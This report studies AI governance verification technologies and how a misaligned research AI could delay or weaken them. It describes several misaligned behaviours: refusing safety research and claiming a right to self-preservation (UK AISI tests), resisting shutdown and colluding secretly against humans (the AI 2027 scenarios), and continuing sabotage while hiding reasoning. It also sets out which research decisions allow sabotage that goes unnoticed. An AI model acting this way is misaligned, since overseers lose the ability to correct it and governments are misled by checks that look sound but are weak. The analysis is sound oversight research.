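# AI governance verification technologies, and how a misaligned research AI could delay or weaken them

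## The technologies that check AI rules, and what it means to delay or weaken them

AI governance verification technologies are devices, records and proofs that let one party check whether another follows a rule about advanced AI. The rule may come from a national law or a treaty between rivals. Most of these technologies are unfinished, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research needed to finish them. A research AI (an AI system that does or directs scientific and engineering work) might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users do not intend. A misaligned research AI would be well placed to delay or weaken these technologies.

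*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that caps the computation in a single training run. No run may use more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), and any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and monitoring. If the owner of a hall of 1,000 identical chips declares a run of half the permitted size, an inspector who comes to check will find very little to see. The chips hold only what they are working on now, and nothing on the outside of a rack shows what it computed last month.

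Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI training, puts the speed of one Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre chip of the time, at about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, with no idle time, the hall reaches the declared total in about six days and exceeds the cap in about twelve. An inspector who arrives in the third week cannot tell whether the run stopped at the declared total or went on to exceed the cap. Nor can anyone judge from outside what a run was for. Shavit points out that a beneficial model and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

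### Why rules aim at computation

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks and sold mainly to data centres. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so operators join many chips by fast links into a cluster and give each chip a slice of the model. In training, the cluster runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, and needs far less traffic between chips than training does. Once the weights exist, their owner can copy them without leaving a trace, which is one reason to set the rule at the training stage.

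The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five arguments for controlling AI through computation. Advanced AI needs a lot of it, large clusters are easier to detect than data or algorithms, chips can't be copied like files, and their operations can be counted. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A rule on these chips would also leave most computing unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

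None of this is permanent, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. A fixed cap therefore permits increasingly capable models. Training methods that tolerate slow links could also let developers spread a run over many small sites. Governments have still written thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

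### Prover, verifier and the words for trust

The prover is the party that must show it follows the rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. A prover can be a company or a state. Shavit assumes that the prover would like to break the rule but will do so only if it can still look compliant. This is sensible because a prover that doesn't mind being caught can leave the agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that a verifier must establish: the declared runs happened as declared, those runs obeyed the rule, the declared clusters ran no other large jobs, and no large cluster is missing from the declarations. A cheating prover needs to get only one false claim past the verifier and will pick the easiest. In an invented example, if a verifier would catch a false training record nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only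 one time in ten, the prover will hide a cluster, and the whole arrangement will catch about one violation in ten.

Because the inspector cannot tell what a chip did in the past by examining it, the alternative is attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how attestation usually works inside a device. Each layer of software measures the next one before starting it, so the final report contains a chain of measurements from the first start-up code to the operating system.

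A chain like that begins with the root of trust, usually a secret key and start-up code in the chip. A glossary entry from the US standards agency, NIST's *roots of trust*, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". An Estonian security glossary entry, AKIT's *root of trust*, describes it as a component whose misbehaviour nobody can detect. Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) explains that "trusted" in computer security means only that the system's security depends on the component, whether or not the component deserves that trust.

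Whether a mechanism is adequate depends on the threat model, which specifies whom the mechanism must withstand and what access and resources they have. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: commercial firms, which would mostly try to bypass a mechanism through software; well-funded groups capable of some physical attacks; and states with chip-analysis laboratories and possible influence over the supply chain. A lock that is adequate against a firm avoiding a licence fee may be nearly worthless against a state.

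### The five technologies

**Chip location tracking** is meant to show that a chip is where its owner says it is, or at least that it is not in a forbidden country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China. Regular location checks on those chips would have exposed the move. However, such checks don't show what a chip is used for, and they work only on chips that take part in the scheme. Many chips are hard to find by other means. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a search of large sites that located the buildings for only 15% of some 20.2 million leading AI chips.

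**Limits built into the chip** prevent a forbidden use, whereas the other technologies report it. They are one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of a chip or its surrounding equipment that reports on or limits how the chip is used. A chip might need a licence that expires after a set number of operations, or block fast links to more than a set number of other chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises one design, FlexHEG, which would put a guarantee processor (a secure processor that checks and enforces agreed rules) beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. In the hall of 1,000 chips, a built-in limit could stop the run on day six. However, a simple count of operations cannot distinguish a medical model from a weapon, and a limit on one hall has no effect on a second hall full of older chips.

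A **secure enclave** is a protected part of a processor that is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. A verifier could use one to run a safety test on the prover's model and learn the result without seeing the model or showing the prover the test. The enclave's signed report covers only the program and data that went into it, so checking whether the prover deploys the same model elsewhere also requires comparing code and weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that some states could probably break the confidentiality of current enclaves.

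**Training-run attestation** comes closest to answering the inspector's question. It provides evidence that a declared training run used the stated computation, data and code. In Shavit's version, chips occasionally save fingerprints of the weights in their memory, and the prover must supply a training history that would have produced them. Good records can establish what these 1,000 chips did. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that FlexHEG provides no evidence about work in data centres without the equipment, and training records have the same limit. They don't show undeclared compute, meaning chips or workloads that the prover has not reported.

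**Formal verification** is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Its purpose here is to rule out flaws in the code and circuits that the other four technologies need, not to examine the hall itself. The proof does not show that the specification is the right one, or that the factory made the chip that the proof describes. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design files among the unsolved research problems.

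### How one check depends on another

With all five in place, the verifier might begin by confirming that the 1,000 chips are still in the hall. Servers at known places send each chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting that key the main security issue, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. The location check therefore needs a trustworthy chip identity, which needs a root of trust to guard the key. The root of trust is partly code, which decides what software may start and what the key may sign. Someone has to verify that code before the verifier can rely on the signatures.

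A stolen key also makes a chip's training record or operation count unreliable if the same key signs them. A training record is useful only to a verifier who knows which chips should have one, so it also depends on the location check and an accurate register of chips. NIST's *Roots of Trust* states the general rule that a vulnerability in any underlying component can compromise the security mechanisms that rely on it. For anyone reviewing AI-written work, this means a single relaxed requirement does the most damage in the lowest-level and dullest parts of the design, the key storage and the start-up code.

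The dependence is only partial. Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification, and only one relies on features inside the AI chip. Two use separate devices (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). The layers that rely on people are available now. Baker and colleagues think people will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done.

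### Delay and weakening

A research AI could do harm in that unfinished research by delaying a verification mechanism or weakening it. A delayed mechanism is ready only after the decisions it should have governed have been made. A weakened mechanism passes its tests but fails when used on the party it should bind. A misaligned research AI might want either outcome if the finished checks would keep it from pursuing its goals.

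Delay is serious because on-chip mechanisms take years to develop and spread even when everyone is trying. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough chips carry them. Work that began at the end of 2026 would thus reach wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI may well shorten development, but the spread of new chips depends on factories and on how fast owners replace their old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that older chips will keep running for years with few guarantees or none. The number of such chips is also growing. Shavit's figures imply a world stock of fewer than two million AI chips in 2022, while Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million. The two counts may not cover quite the same chips, but the stock is clearly growing, and each year of delay adds many chips that the eventual mechanism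 will not cover, or will cover only through a retrofit.

A delay would be hard to notice, because expert estimates vary so much that almost any pace of progress looks normal. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some experts think hardware checks that would work between states could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think they are impossible.

Weakening is easiest to see in the location check. Suppose the chip's key was originally required to survive an owner with a laboratory and unlimited time, but during the project this became a requirement to survive attacks over the network. The engineers build to the new requirement, the chips answer every challenge correctly, the testers find no fault, and the test report is accurate. The mechanism still fails against the state that owns the chips, which is the state it was built to constrain. A weakened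 form is a mechanism that works as described but fails against the party it was meant to bind. It can arise without bad intent. CNAS observes that commercial hardware security typically does not aim to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the device in hand. A team that adopts commercial parts without changing the threat model will therefore build the weakened form by default.

Weakening a check can be worse than delaying it. A government that knows it has no check can refuse to sign an agreement, sign a narrower one, or insist on physical inspections, which Scher and Thiergart stress can often replace technology that is not ready. A government that trusts a faulty check signs an agreement it would otherwise have rejected and holds back its own training runs while the other side continues. It may also give up other protections, such as wide export controls, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest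 reliable hardware checks could make less necessary. If the checks are unreliable, the government will not get back the chips it allowed to be exported because of them.

An imperfect mechanism can still be useful if its limits are stated accurately, because a verifier who knows them can send inspectors where it is weak. Ansari argues that protection need not be absolute, but should make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and should leave evidence when a state tampers with its own chips. The danger is that the verifier overestimates what the mechanism can withstand. Rejecting every imperfect mechanism, however, causes delay, which might serve a misaligned research AI's aims just as well.

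Delay and weakening can each lead to the other. Ansari warns that a false sense of security holds back the development of something more robust. A weakened mechanism may therefore delay its own replacement by years. If delay lasts until a crisis forces governments to deploy whatever exists, they will do so without the research and testing that would have shown where it fails.

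## Judging whether the research AI has a motive to hold verification back

Delay and weakening would both serve an AI that wanted to escape the checks. Whether any research AI wants that is a separate question, and a much less settled one. The argument that it might has four premises:

- The AI has lasting goals of its own, which differ from those of its developers and users.
- It foresees that working verification would limit the computing power it can use or the successors it can help to build.
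- It can influence the research that verification depends on.
- It expects that nobody will notice.

All four conditions must hold, so the probability of the whole is the product of their probabilities, each assuming the earlier ones are true. With invented figures of 30%, 70%, 80% and 40%, the result is about 7%, which is still uncomfortably high for a mechanism that a treaty depends on. The last three figures may well rise together from one generation of models to the next, because a more capable AI will probably understand its situation better, do more of the research and conceal more.

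### Goals that last

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of the years to 2030, describes how an AI might acquire goals that nobody chose. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model may pick up drives that help with this, such as a tendency to present its results in the best light. Developers also reward honesty, but only where they can check it, so the model may end up honest only about things they can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their account of what happens inside the network is partly speculation.

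A language model often starts a task with no memory of the previous one, but it can still have the same goal in both, because every copy runs on the same weights and so has the same dispositions. A thousand copies working on different parts of a chip could share a bias without communicating.

The AI may have no goals that give it a motive to hold verification back. It may work diligently on a task and have no preferences about anything afterwards, in which case it has no reason to care whether location tracking arrives in 2030 or 2035. Present evidence doesn't rule this out. But unselfish goals could also give an AI a motive. More computing power helps with almost any large aim, so an AI trying to cure diseases quickly could see a cap on computation as an obstacle. An AI might also disapprove of a rule on what it considers ethical grounds, and something close to this appeared in the UK tests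 described below.

### What the AI would lose, and to whom

A research AI would need little skill to foresee the effect of verification, because the proposals are public and many are explicitly intended to limit training runs. It is harder to say which limits a misaligned AI would mind.

A cap on training mostly restrains models that do not exist yet. A model already in use could benefit from such a cap, since a successor with different goals might replace it. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned Agent-4 puts its main effort into giving its successor the goals Agent-4 wants it to have. An AI that could not do this might prefer to have no successor, and would then want the check on training to be strong. The same AI could still object to a check on inference, because it needs inference to run. So a reviewer has to consider the motive separately for each rule and for each AI that works on it.

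A misaligned AI in one country has reason to fear a rival AI in another, so it may want verification that restrains the rival. It would prefer checks that are strict abroad and lax at home, but a treaty under which both sides install the same device makes that difficult. The AI must then decide whether restraining its rival is worth being restrained itself. A research AI in this position might do excellent work on verification in order to restrain its rival, a motive its developers would not like.

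The rivals might also make a deal with each other. In two scenarios from the same group of forecasters, the outcome depends on such a deal.

### Two fictional treaties

In the main ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, hands over its research to Agent-5, an AI that Agent-4 has designed to serve Agent-4's interests. China's leading AI, which is also misaligned but in a somewhat different way, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. By 2029 both countries have many new weapons. As a way out, the AIs propose that each country retire its AI and run a shared successor, Consensus-1, built to want both nations to flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, under the motto "trust, but verify". The United States ceremoniously replaces the AI on its chips under international monitoring, and China follows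 a similar procedure. The deal is a sham, because Consensus-1 has the distorted values of both its designers, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

The monitors in this story may have identified exactly which chips ran Consensus-1. The specification failed, and so did the assumption that two rival designers would keep each other honest. That assumption holds only while the designers have no common interest against the people they work for.

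Two earlier episodes are closer to ordinary research. Agent-4 learns how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, which would help humans align it, but delays them by saying the subject is too complicated to explain. Later, Agent-5 builds a tool for reading a model's thoughts that gives correct results in every test case and then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign. This is a weakened mechanism because it passes its tests but fails against the party it was meant to bind.

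In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company isolates copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, questions them separately, and shuts the model down after their stories contradict one another. The United States and China then consider a treaty, but neither is convinced that the technical checks could guarantee the other's honesty, so they sign nothing. The United States instead tightens export controls and requires location tracking and other tamper-resistant mechanisms on all chips.

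The second scenario is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Here OpenBrain has two close American competitors, and Agent-4 does not let itself be shut down. It spreads copies of itself around the world and allies with Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI. A third system, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States. After a drone attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the three AIs negotiate a treaty and design a version of Consensus-1 to enforce it.

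This version depends heavily on hardware. Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips. That requires new treaty-compliant chips that can run nothing else, and factories need nearly a year to make enough of them. Other ways of checking workloads exist but are not ready for worldwide use, so governments begin with measures that an inspector can confirm by looking. They switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast links between the remaining chips, while intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared compute below 5% of the total. Some months later, tamper-resistant "server verifiers" let auditors confirm that large clusters are not training models, and owners may then reconnect their chips.

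The checks in this story work because the misaligned AIs want the treaty to hold. But Consensus-1 also enforces a second agreement that divides outer space among the AIs, with half for Deep-2, a quarter for Agent-4, and a quarter for Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House about this agreement, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 do not tell the governments they serve. A reviewer who checked only whether the chips enforced the treaty would have approved them without discovering the second agreement.

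The two scenarios show that their premises can fit together without contradiction, and they describe some failures that a reviewer might not have thought to look for. They are not evidence that AIs will behave this way, because misalignment is a premise of both scenarios rather than a finding. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they call much of it guesswork. The second doesn't confirm the first, since it borrows most of its assumptions.

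### Where research work shapes the result

The premise that AI can influence research has stronger evidence than any other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates of how often agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

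The effect may be larger at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

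People still choose the direction of research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports usage data showing that agents contributed to more stages of research between January and August but seldom did high-level planning. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. They add that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code and data, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems. These findings concern research on AI itself, but chip security also needs laboratories, factories and standards committees, where an AI has less influence for now.

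An AI that does not set the agenda can still affect it, because the people who set it read the AI's summaries and estimates. The table below lists the main decisions through which research work shapes a verification mechanism. The innocent explanations draw partly on *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026). The paper describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper from start to finish, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. Recurring faults included a bias towards defaults from the training data, drift away from the plan when work became difficult, and loss of context over long tasks.

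| Decision | Possible harm | Innocent explanation that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Work on the mechanism starts too late to matter | Other projects promise quicker results or have a paying customer |
| Feasibility estimates | Funders abandon a workable approach, or spend years on a hopeless one | The field is new and human experts disagree just as widely |
| Threat model | The team designs against a dishonest firm when the real opponent is a state | Commercial security usually aims at weaker attackers, and models fall back on familiar defaults, as Trehan and Chopra found |
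| Parameters | A limit or tolerance is too generous to catch the violation that matters | A generous value reduces cost and false alarms |
| Code | The program leaves out something that the specification required | The agent drifted from the plan or lost track of an earlier instruction |
| Tests | The tests cover only what the mechanism already handles well | The hard cases need equipment or time that the team lacks |
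| Draft standards | Loose wording lets a weak product qualify | The committee compromised, perhaps with companies that oppose chip tracking |

Later work can expose an error in the code more easily than an error higher up in the table. A test written from the specification should fail if a program omits a required step. But if the threat model is wrong, the specification, code and tests will still be consistent, and the project will look healthy. An AI with a motive to hold verification back would therefore gain more by influencing the early decisions, even though agents currently do most of their work on the later ones.

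Innocent reasons for a choice mostly lead to the same results as harmful ones, which is verification that is cheaper, looser or later. A reviewer can't learn much about the AI's motive from a series of lenient choices alone, because hurried people with limited budgets make similar choices.

### The risk of being noticed

The strongest practical objection to the argument is that resistance would expose the AI. A model that refuses to work on verification, or produces obviously bad work, gives its developers a reason to retrain or replace it. An AI that wants to keep its goals should therefore do the work properly.

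Suppose the AI gains *G* if it holds the work back unnoticed and loses *L* if it is caught, and the probability of being caught is *p*. Holding back is worthwhile for the AI when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently when *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *G*, holding back is worthwhile only if the AI expects less than a 10% chance of being caught. Open refusal would not be worthwhile in that case, because *p* is close to 1.

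But *L* depends on what the AI is caught doing. Someone who finds a hidden flaw with no plausible excuse may shut the project down, but someone who finds a tolerance that is too generous will probably correct it and carry on, leaving the AI almost no worse off. The objection therefore applies much better to flagrant sabotage than to the kinds of decision in the table. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) describes similar caution in its fictional Agent-5, which lets humans read real code that they cannot understand because showing them fake code would be too risky.

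How well people notice sabotage is partly an empirical question. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports an experiment in which a red team could interfere at any stage of a research project, and auditors had difficulty detecting it. The paper also says that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covert underperformance. An AI may also misjudge its chance of being caught. An overconfident AI would attempt sabotage too early and give itself away, which would be the best outcome for everyone else.

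### What the UK tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has run the most direct tests of whether models sabotage research when they have the chance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a leading AI company. Another model played the human users and simulated the computer system, so nothing the tested model did had real effects.

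In every scenario, the assistant had to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, for example by writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitoring tool. By doing the job badly, it could leave that model less changed or closer to the assistant's own values. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the activity, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself.

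The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms. In most of them, the model had done something less than ideal with a reasonable justification. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Some refusals were about procedure, for example that an AI should not take part in its own training without human approval. Others came from disagreement with the aim of the research. The models sometimes stated that self-preservation is valid in some circumstances and that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it sees fit.

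This bears on the first premise in two ways. First, the models had views about which research should happen, and those views affected what work got done, but the models stated them openly rather than sabotaging the work in secret. Second, the overall refusal rate was about the same whether the assistant itself or another model was to be changed. If self-preservation had been driving the refusals, the assistant should have refused more often when it was the one to be changed.

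A well-known weakness of these tests is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned this possibility. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered without first reasoning in writing, and in 17.1% when it reasoned. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning. Mentioning a test does not mean that the model believed it was in one, and models often went on to treat the situation as real. Still, when the researchers asked directly, the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from records of real use by the high stakes of the tasks.

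Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, then tested four newer Claude models: Mythos Preview, a preview of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to UK AISI's own summary, the study used 297 scenarios, in all of which the model worked alone on a complete task. The researchers again found no unprompted sabotage. Refusals had fallen almost to zero in the two newest models, but all four sometimes completed only part of a task.

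The second study also used a new test, in which a separate model wrote realistic records of an assistant that had begun to sabotage its research. The researchers cut the records off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. The model could then correct the problem or carry on.

| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
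| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 Preview | 0% |

Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. When the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, its private reasoning didn't match what it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know the cause.

It is unclear how much weight this result deserves as evidence of motive, since a model that continues a story someone else began may be imitating the pattern, with no goal of its own. The result matters more for practice. Verification projects will last for years and pass from one model to another, and a later model might inherit flawed work and keep up the pretence. The clean result for Opus 4.7 also needs some care, because Kirk and colleagues found that this model was notably more likely to remark,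 unprompted, that it might be in a test.

Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios is only partly reassuring. If the scenarios were independent random samples of real work, a model with a true sabotage rate of 1% would still show none about one time in twenty. But they are not random samples, and an AI that chose when to sabotage would not act at random. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage only when highly confident of escaping detection. Neither study tested work on verification hardware, such as setting the threat model for a secure enclave or estimating when location tracking would be ready, and the results may not carry over to such work.

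Newer models make this kind of test harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts. OpenAI did not report that the model had set out to sabotage research, but a clean result is weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests.

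### Flaws that need no motive

Much of what a reviewer might take as a sign that an AI is holding work back also appears in ordinary AI research, where no one has proposed a motive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method that worked as well as a recent one designed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They had never seen the human method. The best attempt achieved 15% of its gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

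Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

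A research AI's preference for its own work could seriously damage a verification project. Suppose a team asks the AI to choose between a threat model it drafted and a stricter one from an outside engineer. If the AI favours its own draft because it is its own, the team ends up with the weaker threat model. This could happen even if the AI doesn't care about verification.

Agents also disregard instructions. In tests described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents working on the same questions as unpublished human studies ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek a review and how long the paper could be. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An obstacle left out of a feasibility report on chip security could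 set a government back by years.

Because these faults are so common, finding one is only weak evidence of motive. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI is holding the work back, then finds that it overstated a test result. If a saboteur would do this 90% of the time and an ordinary model 60% of the time, the reviewer should raise the estimate to only about 7%. These numbers are also invented, but any two rates this close would change the estimate about as little. Stronger evidence would be something that ordinary carelessness would rarely produce, such as private reasoning that contradicts the report.

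The faults do the same harm whether or not the AI intended them. If a location check has an overstated test result, the check is weak and the team that commissioned it has to repeat the test either way.

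## Setting the requirements: what must be proved, and against whom

Most of a mechanism's strength depends on a few pages of requirements written before engineering begins, because later tests and proofs can only establish whether the mechanism meets them. A research AI may well have drafted these pages, which should specify what claim the prover must establish, which adversary the mechanism must withstand, how much physical access that adversary has, how many misses and false alarms the verifier will tolerate, and what happens when evidence is missing.

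### The claim

The claim "No training run may exceed 10^24 operations" does not define a run. Ansari lists several ways to make a model more capable without one large declared run. A developer can fine-tune a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. It can also enlarge a model after its first training, or train a new model on the outputs of a bigger one that it never releases. Ansari cites a calculation by the research institute RAND that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could be reported as 58 separate runs of 10^22. A better claim would limit the total operations used to train a given model's weights, including those used to train any model it learned from.

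The claim must also cover work that the prover does not declare. Two of the four claims that Baker and colleagues list are about declared work, and the other two rule out undeclared work, on known chips or in a hidden cluster. Declared work needs separate checks for accuracy and compliance, because a prover might accurately declare a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices the missing approval.

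A system that checks only declared work can miss a large violation even if it makes no errors. In 30 days at full speed, the hall of 1,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The declared run of 5 × 10^23 takes less than six days. The verifier replays the training record and finds it accurate, then tests the model and finds that it complies. But the chips had 24 more days, enough for about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or twice the cap. To detect undeclared work in those days, the verifier needs an account of all the chips' time, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Even that would miss work done in a second, hidden hall.

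Small violations can also add up. A prover might do 60% of a forbidden run in spare time on declared chips and the rest in a hidden cluster, staying below the threshold in both places. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that uses thousands of leading chips for several months. At the speed assumed here, 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's cap. A team that applies the scheme to the treaty's lower cap has to check that each part still works for smaller jobs.

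### Six layers of checking

Each of Baker and colleagues' six layers, in its full form, covers both declared and undeclared work, so the layers can back one another up.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software, which logs the chip's work and signs the log | The verifier must trust whoever designed and made the chip |
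| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate the total work, while a trusted cluster repeats parts of the declared work | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations under legal and practical protection | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
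| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If three layers each miss a violation 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. This is the main argument for redundancy, since no single layer has to be excellent. But redundancy helps only with violations that more than one layer can detect, so three checks on declared work would not help find a hidden cluster.

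The failures may not be independent either. If one research AI writes the software that analyses the chip logs, network data and sensor readings, a single wrong assumption about what training looks like could make all three layers fail together, leaving the combined miss rate close to 30%. The requirements should therefore assign the layers to separate teams and, where AI does the work, to different models. This would only partly solve the problem, since models that learned from similar data may make similar mistakes.

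Whistleblowers and interviews don't share these software faults. But they depend on people knowing what a data centre is doing, and fewer people will know as AI takes over its operation.

### The adversary

A smuggler wants chips that still work for the buyer and will never present them for inspection, whereas a company keeps its chips where inspectors can find them. A state's laboratories can take a chip apart, but Ansari thinks editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state. The more serious threat from a state is a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, because it reaches every chip in the production run. Treaty requirements must therefore cover chip factories as well as data centres.

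An AI that runs the data centre fits none of these descriptions. It has no laboratory, but it may control the schedules, logs and software updates, and it could direct technicians who believe they are doing routine maintenance. It might also act without its owner's knowledge, in which case the owner would unknowingly make a false declaration. Threatening the owner with sanctions would do little to deter such an AI. The verifier should therefore not trust the data centre's records, even when it trusts the owner.

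One way to choose a threat model is to assume the worst. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes four pessimistic assumptions: training works almost as well across scattered sites, better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. A design that survives these conditions should also work in easier ones. Even under these assumptions, they think a few years of intense effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. But requiring every mechanism to withstand the worst case would delay simpler checks, so it is better to name the adversary for each mechanism and deploy the easier mechanisms first.

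The choice of adversary also affects how finished a technology appears. Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates their readiness on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Several mechanisms receive two ratings:

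| Mechanism | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising AI training from usage data | With cooperative cloud providers: currently deployable | Against deliberate disguise: near-term |
| Location tracking | In software, by timing signals: near-term | In hardware with strong tamper resistance: requires R&D |
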